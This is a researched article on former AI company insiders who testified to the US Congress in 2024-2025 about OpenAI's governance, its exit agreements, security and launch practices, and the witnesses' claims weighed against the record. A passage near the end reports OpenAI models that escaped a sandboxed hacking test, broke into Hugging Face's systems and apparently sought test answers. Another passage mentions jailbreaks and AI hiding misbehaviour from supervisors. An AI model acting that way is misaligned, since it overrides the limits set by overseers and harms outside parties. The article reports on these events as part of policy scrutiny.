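# AI company insiders and whistleblowers before the US Congress, 2024 to 2025

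## Who are the insiders, and what kept them from speaking?

Former employees and board members of the leading artificial intelligence companies testified to the US Congress in 2024 and 2025 about how those companies handle danger. In the best-known session, on 17 September 2024, a Senate subcommittee heard from two former insiders at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and two people who had worked at Google and Meta. Eight months later, senators of both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to protect employees who warn of such dangers. Much of what the witnesses said about speaking out concerned events in the ten months before the hearing, most of them at OpenAI.

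OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their stated goal is often artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term without an agreed definition. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Saunders (2024) quoted to the senators in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, defined it more loosely as AI roughly as smart as a human, and named seven companies that pursue it: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. Toner thought the exact wording mattered little for policy, since the money and talent were going into the project whatever people called it.

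Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, which OpenAI has defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people. Grassley (2024) quoted that definition in a letter to the company, discussed below. Saunders gave the Senate two examples: AI systems that carry out cyberattacks on their own, and systems that help someone create a new biological weapon. Others fear that people could lose control of AI systems altogether.

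An insider here is a current or former employee or board member who speaks from direct knowledge of an AI company. A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger that the company has not made public. Many insiders who testify only explain how a company works or argue for a policy. A spokesman also knows the company from within, but speaks with its permission and on its behalf. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, made much the same distinction at the September hearing when he said that executives who had testified earlier "always seem to have a very significant financial interest in what they're saying" (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). That is fair, but insiders can have interests too, since a former employee may still own shares in the company or may have gone to work for a rival.

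### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board that governed OpenAI removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of its directors, including Toner, were independent and held no shares. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) gave one reason and no examples. It said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board's work. On 21 November the company decided to take Altman back. Toner and a fellow director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats, and OpenAI said the new board would set up an independent committee to oversee a review of what had happened.

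The law firm WilmerHale did the review, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the board's decision to a loss of trust. According to the passage that 9to5Mac (2024) quoted, the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or from the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI's summary says WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their powers but in haste, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer them, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Toner and McCauley responded with a joint statement, which appeared in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), repeating what they had told the investigators: "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable."

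Sworn evidence came much later, in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused Altman of abandoning the company's charitable mission. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported the testimony in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause". Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and another director who had removed Altman, confirmed writing a 2023 memo to the board that described a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever had later signed a letter asking for Altman's return, to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman disputed the accusations, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher by then at Anthropic, wrote in a declaration filed in the same litigation that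 Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of certain company practices (Fortune, 2025).

The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 because it found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had been candid. On the evidence so far, the directors fired Altman because they no longer trusted what he told them, not because of a danger in a particular product. These reasons are different, though they are hard to separate for a board whose job was to oversee a possibly dangerous technology.

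### The resignations and the exit agreements

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 after three years of researching how people can understand and control AI systems. In mid-May the two leaders of his old team, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within days of each other. OpenAI had set up that team, Superalignment, in 2023 to work on controlling AI much smarter than humans, and had said it would commit 20% of its computing power to this work over four years. Leike at first posted only "I resigned", then wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". NBC Los Angeles (2024) reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and was moving some of its members to other work. The company gave no comment on the record but pointed to a post in which Altman said he was sad to see Leike go and agreed that there was more to do. The co-founder Greg Brockman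 followed with a statement from himself and Altman defending OpenAI's record of raising awareness of AGI's risks and opportunities.

That same month, the news site Vox reported a likely reason people had left so quietly. According to IT Brew's (2024) summary of the story, OpenAI's standard exit paperwork required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep that promise secret. This kind of promise is called a non-disparagement agreement. An ordinary confidentiality agreement protects private information, but a non-disparagement agreement can also bar a person from making criticisms based on public facts.

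Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke, stood to lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned by working there. Business Insider noted that equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, since employees accept a lower salary in the hope that their shares will become valuable. A Californian employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

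Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) values the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo believed at the time that he had lost it.

Altman apologised on X, in a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the clause should not have existed. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it only about a month before.

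Vox then obtained company documents that made both accounts harder to believe. One was a separation letter, which Hasnain quotes from Vox's second report. It told departing staff plainly that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units, and Kwon, the strategy chief, had signed it. Altman, the chief executive, had signed incorporation papers from April 2023, and Gizmodo read the leaked documents as a sign that he did know. Neither apology mentioned that the two men had signed papers that contained or accompanied the threat, though their signatures do not prove that they read every clause.

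On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told its former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. On those terms, Kokotajlo's equity was safe after all. Kwon apologised for the distress to former colleagues and promised that the company would "work even harder to be better". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported one exception to the release, for agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee.

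Saunders described the same agreement to the senators in September. He said OpenAI gave it to every departing employee, and "you would lose all the equity you had in the company" if you did not sign. If you signed, you could not criticise the company or tell anyone that you had signed. This is among the best-supported claims any witness made that day, because OpenAI had already conceded the core of it in a letter to former staff. The company's defence is that it never carried out the threat. That is probably true but only partly relevant, because a threat to take away most of someone's savings works even if nobody carries it out, particularly when the people under threat are not allowed to discuss it with each other.

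Staff released from non-disparagement obligations were still bound by ordinary confidentiality duties. When Hawley asked Toner how accurate Altman's statements to the board had been, she offered to answer only as far as she could "without breaching any confidentiality obligations", and then relied largely on incidents the press had already reported.

### The open letter, the complaint and the senators' letters

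On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven of the thirteen signed by name, including Kokotajlo and Saunders. The other six, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

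Its argument runs as follows. AI companies know a good deal about the dangers of their systems that outsiders do not, and they have only weak duties to share it with governments. Until governments oversee them properly, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, and confidentiality agreements keep those employees quiet. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four things:

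1. No agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, and no interference with anyone's vested equity because of such criticism.
2. A process that lets current and former staff raise concerns anonymously, in a way they can verify, with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. A culture that lets staff raise such concerns openly, including with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
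4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request is the most demanding, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that once an anonymous process existed, an employee should use it first. Until then, they wanted the freedom to go to the public.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems". Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer suggested that the charges looked thin because the signatories' agreements stopped them from saying more. That could well be right, but an outsider cannot check it.

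One or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and followed up with a letter to its chair on 1 July. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that the letter asked the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting concerns to regulators. The letter alleged that OpenAI had made employees waive their right to federal whistleblower payments, and it requested a fine for each improper agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, the whistleblowers' lawyer, Kohn (2024), called the agreements "clear violations" of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law passed after the 2008 crisis. These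 were allegations, not findings. OpenAI responded in July that it had removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process, but those terms covered criticism of the company, while the complaint concerned reports to the government.

In late July, five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would promise not to enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, according to the text from Schatz's office. Kwon made that promise, again with an exception for mutual agreements, NDTV (2024) reported.

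Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has pressed agencies and companies about gagging clauses for more than a decade, wrote separately to OpenAI on 1 August. The whistleblowers had given his office their letter to the SEC, and his staff had already asked OpenAI for documents on 19 and 29 July. Grassley asked the company to answer three sets of questions by 15 August. He wanted to know whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and to see the new versions if it had. He also asked how many times since 2023 employees had sought to disclose information to federal authorities and whether OpenAI had let them, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. The second set of questions implies that employees had been asking their employer for permission to talk to the government.

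OpenAI replied publicly the same day. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Washington Post that company policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency, and that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms in May (Press Herald, 2024, reprinting the Post's story). Altman posted much the same on X. Grassley's office said the company had not yet handed over the documents. About a week later, two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, sent Altman another letter that covered the exit clauses again (Warren and Trahan, 2024). Orrick (2024) lists five subjects in the letter, including the "Integrity Line", a phone line that OpenAI ran for employees with concerns.

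### Why existing law gave little cover

Even when an employee had never signed anything, or OpenAI had released them, usually nobody could say whether the law would help if the company fired them for speaking. The United States has no single whistleblower statute. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but Sayidali and colleagues explain that it covers only government employees. Private-sector workers have separate laws that each cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. State laws mostly protect reports of legal violations, and New York is the only exception Sayidali and colleagues name.

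Suppose an engineer believes her company squeezed the safety tests for a new model into a single week to meet a launch date. In 2024 no federal statute required those tests, and the safety pledges that OpenAI and other companies had made to the White House were voluntary. The engineer would be reporting a danger and perhaps a broken promise, neither of which is a crime. If the company fired her for reporting it, she would have trouble finding a law that the company had broken.

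Toner said at the hearing that a potential whistleblower does not want to "take a guess" at whether a worry is "enough of a financial issue that the SEC would cover me". Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who was chairing, agreed that failing to build safety features into a product is "not illegal perhaps", so a strict reading of whistleblower law might not cover it. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, said that no one inside the company explains when and how to report, and that employees face the company's lawyers alone, possibly without a salary to pay for their own.

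The gap also helps explain why the formal complaint in 2024 went to a financial regulator and dealt largely with the wording of employment contracts, even though the signatories of the open letter were worried about bioweapons and loss of control. Existing law arguably forbade contracts that gag employees. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover warnings of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking.

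### How a hearing and a bill work

The Senate Judiciary Committee's page for the September session, *Oversight of AI* (2024), lists four witnesses and Blumenthal as chair, a position held by a member of the majority party. According to the senators' announcement, distributed by Public (2024), it was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress.

A hearing produces a public record and some publicity, but it does not itself change the law. Witnesses submit written testimony and then read out a shorter version. At this hearing they first swore to tell the truth, and Blumenthal entered their full written texts in the record. Senators then questioned them in five-minute rounds, which cut many exchanges short. Members also came and went because the Senate was voting that afternoon. Senators can send further questions in writing afterwards. *Oversight of A.I* (2023), the printed record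 of a Senate Judiciary Committee session, includes answers to such questions from Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft.

A new law starts with a bill introduced by a member of Congress. The Senate or the House refers the bill to a committee, which may amend it and vote to send it on, but most bills never get past this stage. A bill that clears committee needs time on the floor. In the Senate, that depends heavily on the party leaders and often on 60 of the 100 senators agreeing to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, told the witnesses that two of her bills on AI in elections had passed the Rules Committee, but that the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, had "an issue with them". She doubted that they would reach the floor in time.

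Each Congress lasts two years, and sponsors must start again with any bill that has not passed by then. When Toner and Saunders testified, the sitting Congress had less than four months left. Sponsors who cannot get floor time for a bill sometimes try to attach it to one that Congress is almost certain to pass, most often the yearly defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act.

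## What did the former OpenAI insiders tell the Senate, and does the record support them?

Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021, so she saw what the executives chose to tell the directors. She also knew researchers and executives across the industry. William Saunders, who was on the technical staff until February 2024, could see how his colleagues handled the models day to day. Both had left before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 that September, two of the models they told the senators about.

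Saunders and Toner testified partly from first-hand knowledge. Saunders had seen OpenAI's internal security and the Superalignment team, and Toner had heard directly from people in the labs what they believed about AGI. The two relied wholly or partly on other people's reports for what they said about the release of GPT-4 in India, the hurried launch of GPT-4o and the biological risk from o1. Saunders's estimate of when AI might become catastrophically dangerous was a forecast that nobody could have checked in 2024.

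Toner discussed India and GPT-4o, and Saunders gave his 10% forecast, only in answer to questions, so none of this is in their written testimony. The exact wording of those answers needs some care because the source, an online transcript that Hendrix published, contains errors, such as "their 4.0 model" for GPT-4o and "GPT-01" for o1.

### How soon people in the labs expect AGI

Toner saw the biggest gap between insiders and the public in their views of AGI. Toner wrote that people in public debate often treat it as a "science-fiction pipe dream" or "a marketing ploy", while the scientists and engineers trying to build it are entirely serious. Many of them think they can reach it within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. Toner told the senators that many also think success could be disastrous, even to the point of "literal human extinction".

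Toner attested to what these people believe but did not claim that they were right. She said she did not know how long there was to prepare for AI smarter than humans, or how hard such AI would be to control.

Leaders in the field had said similar things in public, and Toner quoted several of them in a footnote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10% and 25%. Altman said the bad case was "lights out for all of us". Geoffrey Hinton thought humanity had a better than even chance of surviving superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human. In May 2023 a group of researchers and chief executives, including Altman, published a one-sentence statement calling it "a global priority" to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. A New Atlantis article that reprinted the statement also cites a 2022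 survey of experts, whose median answer was a 10% chance that people would fail to control advanced AI and that humanity would die out, or permanently lose its power, as a result.

These statements support most, but not all, of Toner's claim. She also wrote that many chief executives and respected experts think it possible, "even likely", that people would be unable to control AI smarter than themselves. The people she quoted thought it possible, but none of them called it likely, and Hinton gave survival better than even odds.

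A belief also isn't well founded just because insiders hold it. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to take a job building it, so people inside these companies are probably more confident that it will come soon than computer scientists in general. But the belief does seem sincere. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing his equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI, which is hard to explain as marketing.

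### Who could have taken GPT-4

Saunders's most specific accusation was about security. He wrote that for long periods OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass the access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. When he read the statement aloud, he said "employees" instead of "engineers", so it is unclear whether he meant to include people outside the technical staff.

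Someone who steals a model copies its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and can then run it without the company's permission or safeguards. Saunders was particularly worried about foreign governments. He told Blumenthal that if another country stole an advanced system before anyone understood that it was dangerous, the two countries could end up in a standoff, each afraid that the other would use it.

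Saunders did not say that anyone had taken GPT-4. He gave no dates, did not say whether OpenAI had since fixed the vulnerabilities, and did not describe them, which would have been unwise in public. Still, he was in a position to know first-hand what he could reach himself, and he could reasonably infer that colleagues with similar access could reach it too. His figure of "hundreds" is presumably an estimate.

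He attributed the security problems he described to OpenAI's goal of "maintaining research velocity", which made the company reluctant to adopt security measures that created extra work for researchers or slowed them down. Jan Leike, his manager for much of that time, said when he resigned in May 2024 that security was among the subjects that deserved much more of the company's effort. That supports the general complaint, although Leike did not mention who could copy GPT-4.

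Saunders acknowledged that OpenAI said publicly that it took security seriously. His account is believable because he gave it under oath and OpenAI was well placed to contradict him. Confirming it would require OpenAI's security records.

### What happened to the Superalignment team

Saunders told the senators that his old team was meant to solve a problem with how developers train current AI systems. Human supervisors reward a system when it appears to be doing the right thing, but a system cleverer than its supervisors might find new ways to manipulate them, or hide its misbehaviour until the company had released it. Saunders said that no one knows how to make sure AGI will be safe, and that his team "had to figure it out as we went along".

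Saunders said the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". News reports had already confirmed the departures and the end of the team, but the shortage of resources is harder to establish. Saunders had firsthand knowledge of it only until February. Leike and Ilya Sutskever stayed for another three months, so he must have learned about that period from others.

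Leike publicly backed the broader point. In posts that Blumenthal read out at the hearing, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for some time, until they "finally reached a breaking point". He then joined Anthropic, a competitor, so he may have had an interest in OpenAI's reputation, but he also knew best what the team had asked for.

OpenAI's promise to give this work 20% of its computing power over four years left some room for argument, because a company could give a team very little at first and intend to make up the difference later. OpenAI could also say that safety researchers elsewhere in the company would use the computing power. Figures for what the team requested and received would settle whether it was short. Without them, the accounts of Saunders and Leike make a shortage likely, though "struggling" may not mean that OpenAI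 refused the team outright.

### GPT-4 in India

Toner had written that her time on the board taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, she gave two examples that she said were already public. One concerned OpenAI's partner Microsoft, which builds OpenAI's models into its products. The two companies had set up a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to coordinate safety. Toner said that when the committee was new, Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without getting its approval.

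Microsoft says the two companies established the committee's processes in 2021 and jointly defined the capability levels that trigger a review before a model is first released or later used in a product. It also says several advanced models, including GPT-4, went through this review. That does not contradict Toner, because Microsoft could have given Indian users access to GPT-4 first and completed the review before the main launch in 2023.

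A test of some kind certainly took place in India. Fortune (2023) reported that on 23 November 2022 a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had written "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not verify the messages, but they resembled those users were getting from Microsoft's new Bing chatbot in February 2023, and Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor. Futurism's *Beta Busted* pointed out that the Indian complaints came more than two months before the Western launch, so Microsoft may have known about the problem in advance. A Microsoft spokesperson called Sydney "an old code name for a chat feature" and seemed to confirm that testing had begun earlier than the public knew. Microsoft did not at first disclose the Indian tests, and Semafor thought this fell short of the company's own principle of transparency.

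None of this shows which model Sydney used in November 2022, or whether the safety board had approved it. The evidence on those points comes from people at OpenAI. Kokotajlo had made a similar complaint in June 2024, which Microsoft disputed when the story appeared. Toner was a director at the time of the test and may have known more than she could tell the senators because of her duty of confidentiality. In summarising a later account of Altman's removal, Windows Central also describes a test of the unreleased GPT-4 in India and reports that Altman did not share the information. OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations.

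Toner's claim is probably right. Two people with inside knowledge of OpenAI have given much the same account, although they may have heard it from the same colleagues. One of the companies apparently went ahead with the test before the safety board had decided. The test reached far fewer people than the eventual launch, but the lapse still matters because a safety board's decision is of little use if the companies do not wait for it.

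A related accusation came out under oath in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports the testimony of Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer. Murati said that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". Murati now runs a competing company, and her testimony does not concern the Indian test. If it is accurate, though, OpenAI's chief executive was willing to bypass a safety review, which is the kind of weakness Toner described to Blumenthal.

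### GPT-4o and the launch date

Toner's other example was GPT-4o, which OpenAI promoted with impressive videos of its voice assistant and launched the day before a Google event that the company knew might upstage it. Toner said people inside OpenAI had since raised concerns that they could not fully carry out the safety commitments the company had made beforehand. She had left the board about six months before the launch and made clear that she had not seen this herself.

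Saunders had left too, but he had watched earlier releases. He told Blumenthal that the company starts telling customers it will ship a product by a certain date, and decides how much safety work to do only after it has picked the date. He said that decision is "subject to office politics", and he blamed the enormous incentive to be seen as the leader in AI. Toner had written that launch dates at some AI companies dictate how much safety work staff can cram in, and she asked the senators to imagine planning rocket launches that way.

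If OpenAI usually worked like this, the complaint about GPT-4o is plausible, but that doesn't show which tests the staff cut short or whether cutting them short made any difference. A short round of testing may be enough for a model that differs little from the one before, and even a long one can miss something important. To judge the launch, an outsider would need the original test plan, the dates on which staff finished each test, and the results OpenAI's executives had when they approved the release. Neither witness provided any of this evidence or was in a position to do so.

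Toner mentioned another possible sign that safety staff had too little influence. She praised the idea of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy for handling models with dangerous capabilities. But she said that, according to public reports, OpenAI had reassigned the well-respected expert it had brought in to run the team responsible for the framework. This is weak evidence by itself, because companies reassign people for many reasons.

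### Toner's answer about Altman's testimony

Hawley read Toner some of what Altman had told senators in 2023. Altman had said that "before releasing any new system, OpenAI conducts extensive testing", that it brings in external experts for detailed reviews and independent audits, and that it puts robust safety and monitoring systems in place. Hawley asked whether that was accurate in her experience. Toner replied, "I believe it is possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way."

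She had good reason to answer no, since that would have made the board's decision to remove Altman look better. Hawley had just quoted her earlier complaint that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She did not withdraw that complaint, but she did not extend it to what he told the Senate.

Toner objected that such a description settles little. An executive can truthfully say that his company tests its products, and senators still will not know how much testing is enough, who decides that, or what incentives those people have. She compared a safety team that helps plan a product from the beginning with one that gets it a couple of weeks before the deadline and is told to make it as good as they can. In both cases, the company could truthfully say that its safety team had worked on the product. She added that the example came from public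 reports and from people across the industry, and that she was not referring to any specific incident at OpenAI.

Altman described what OpenAI does before it releases a system, but Microsoft released GPT-4 in India, so his statement and Toner's account could both be true. A senator who heard only Altman would probably not have guessed that a partner might release a model to the public before the joint safety board had approved it.

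Hawley also asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to vet its products and protect the public. Toner said that depended "entirely on how rapidly their research progresses". She said she had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were correct, but was somewhat less concerned if they were wrong.

### o1 and biological weapons

OpenAI had announced o1 a few days before the hearing. Saunders called it "the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk", because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He had resigned seven months earlier, so he almost certainly relied on what OpenAI had published about o1. If so, the company would have had no reason to dispute him.

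The claim is narrow. Experts already have most of the knowledge they need, and they would still have to do all of the laboratory work after getting a plan. The threat was also a known one, whereas Saunders was more afraid of AI that helps people create new biological weapons. Later in the hearing, he said he was more worried about models that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would class as high-risk. Those models could start to help novices make such weapons, and there are far more novices than experts. He did not put o1 in that group, but he said OpenAI was not ready for the models that would belong there.

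One reason was jailbreaking, in which users get a model to ignore its restrictions. Saunders said it worked on every AI system then available. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its model therefore cannot just instruct the model not to use it, yet many customers will want the same model for harmless purposes.

Saunders used o1 to argue that without rigorous tests, developers might miss a dangerous ability of this kind. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests, but accused it of having "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". With o1, OpenAI does seem to have looked for the danger and found an early form of it. But one good result could not reassure Saunders about what would happen with a more capable model and a closer deadline.

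### A 10% chance within three years

Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses to predict when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders instead said he had put the chance of "something that could be catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more. He thought many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms, and added that it would probably take longer than that. In his written testimony, he separately forecast that someone could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years.

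The three years end in September 2027 if counted from the hearing, or a few months earlier if Saunders was recalling an estimate from before he resigned, as his phrasing may suggest. The forecast was about whether a system able to cause a catastrophe would exist, so it could come true without any catastrophe.

His main example of rapid progress was again o1. He had spent years in high school training for an international computer science competition, and he said that OpenAI's systems had gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal. Competition problems are short and have clear answers, though, unlike most paid work.

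In July 2026, an incident at OpenAI made his forecast look much less speculative. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models, including one it never meant to release, had broken out of an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability. They reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and employs Margaret Mitchell, another witness at the 2024 hearing. OpenAI concluded that the models were trying to get the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

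Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, wrote that observers considered this the first real-world case of AI escaping human control. The immediate consequences were limited, but similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, reported that an outside investigation found OpenAI had missed several chances to notice the activity, going back to late May.

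Saunders told the senators that AI could cause a catastrophe by carrying out cyberattacks on its own, and that OpenAI was not ready for systems that could conduct "unprecedented kinds of cyber attacks". OpenAI called the July attack "an unprecedented cyber incident". By that standard, something close to what he described arrived in less than two years. The attack has no bearing on biological weapons, and it came nowhere near the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI uses to define catastrophic risk. Whether the same models could have done harm on that scale is a matter of judgement.

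ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) quoted a skeptic, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who noted that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares publicly. In his view, the company has always talked about how dangerous its models are, and investors take this to mean that the models are powerful. Toner had told senators not to rely on this marketing explanation. It may well explain some of OpenAI's language, but it cannot explain the attack, which Hugging Face had reported to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

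Others argued that the result should not have surprised anyone, because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test. That is a better objection, since the public never had access to the models in that state. But OpenAI had asked the models to solve a hacking exercise, and they went on to attack a real company unrelated to it.

The incident also recalls Saunders's 2024 complaint that OpenAI put research velocity ahead of security. After the attack, OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", because the models had moved through part of its research network. OpenAI therefore still had serious security weaknesses in 2026, and it accepted that fixing them would slow its researchers down. This does not show that hundreds of engineers could have copied GPT-4 some years earlier, which is a different kind of weakness.

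The testimony about AGI is harder to judge. At the hearing, Toner described AI agents, systems that take actions on their own, as "pretty basic", and said companies initially hoped for something like a personal assistant that could book a flight. Less than two years later, OpenAI's agents found unknown software flaws and combined them to break into another company. That is much closer to the aggressive predictions than to the cautious ones, and so closer to the case in which Toner said she would have serious concerns.

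OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and as of December 2026 nobody has built one. By that definition, any insiders who expected AGI within a year of the hearing were wrong. Those who expected it within three years will be right if it arrives by September 2027. Nobody can check the estimates of 10 or 20 years before 2034.

If no catastrophically dangerous AI system exists by September 2027, that will be only slight evidence against Saunders, who put the chance of one by then at 10%. A sceptic who put it at 1% would have been 99% confident that none would exist, compared with 90% for Saunders, so that outcome would favour the sceptic by only 1.1 to one. If such a system does exist by then, that would favour Saunders by ten to one. His case did not depend on the date. He told Blumenthal that if it was not three years, it would be five or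 ten, and that he had not felt comfortable working for a company that would not take the possibility seriously.

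## Where did the four witnesses agree and disagree?

Helen Toner and William Saunders spoke mostly about the future of AI. Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris had worked mainly on harm AI was already causing, such as discrimination and election disinformation. People with these two concerns often argue, but the four witnesses agreed on much of what Congress should do.

Mitchell (2024), a computer scientist, traced her concern about AI in *Written Testimony* to an incident in 2015, when she was a researcher at Microsoft. She showed an AI system photographs of a huge oil depot explosion that had wounded dozens of people. The system commented on how great the scene was, because it had learned from mostly cheerful text. She joined Google the next year, started a team called Ethical AI, and co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper on the risks of large language models.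 By 2024 she was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, but she testified in a personal capacity.

Harris trained as a sociologist and worked at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023. There he helped lead efforts against election interference and worked on responsible AI. He told the senators that neither team still existed. He had since helped write two California bills on election deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of people or events.

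### Why safety work loses out inside companies

Technology companies give employees little credit for preventing disasters. Harris recalled an acquaintance who thought Harris's work at Facebook sounded interesting but would never join such a team, because its members would have no impact to show at performance reviews. Harris had also heard of managers asking staff to prove that their work had reduced the number of public relations emergencies.

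Mitchell described a longer-term effect, in which people who work on safety and ethics are promoted more slowly than their peers, so fewer of them become the leaders who set a company's norms. Google rewarded "launches" with promotions, so she and her colleagues made their work fit that pattern by launching the model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. Model cards became common across the industry. Mitchell also wanted companies to study the likely harms of a system before they start building it, but that work produces nothing to launch.

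Saunders and Toner saw the same pressure in product schedules, where companies pick a release date and then fit the safety work around it. Competition makes it harder for any one company to be more careful. Harris gave the example of Facebook, which decided in 2018 to show people fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok showed people viral videos instead, and by 2024 Facebook and Instagram were showing much the same videos to win back market share. TikTok might well have grown anyway, so this is weak evidence that Facebook lost users because of its restraint.

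He also said he knew that people in at least two of the biggest technology companies compared regulators to a bear chasing the companies. In this comparison, the bear eats the slowest runner, so a company only needs to spend enough on safety to stay ahead of the worst competitor.

Harris therefore had little faith in voluntary promises. He saw "very little clear progress" on the commitments companies had made to the White House and in an accord on AI and elections. In California, he had watched lobbyists ask legislators at the last minute to change "shall" to "may", which makes a requirement optional. He said the teams that deal with abuse on the big platforms had shrunk dramatically, and TikTok was the only exception he had personally observed. TikTok faced a possible US ban at the time, so its hiring may show that companies do more when they fear a regulator.

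Most of this evidence is anecdotal, and the companies' promotion records would be a much better test. Still, the accounts match closely, even though the witnesses held quite different jobs at different companies. Toner added that people in several companies had told her they wanted outside rules to help them resist the pressure to hurry.

### Is human-level intelligence a sensible target?

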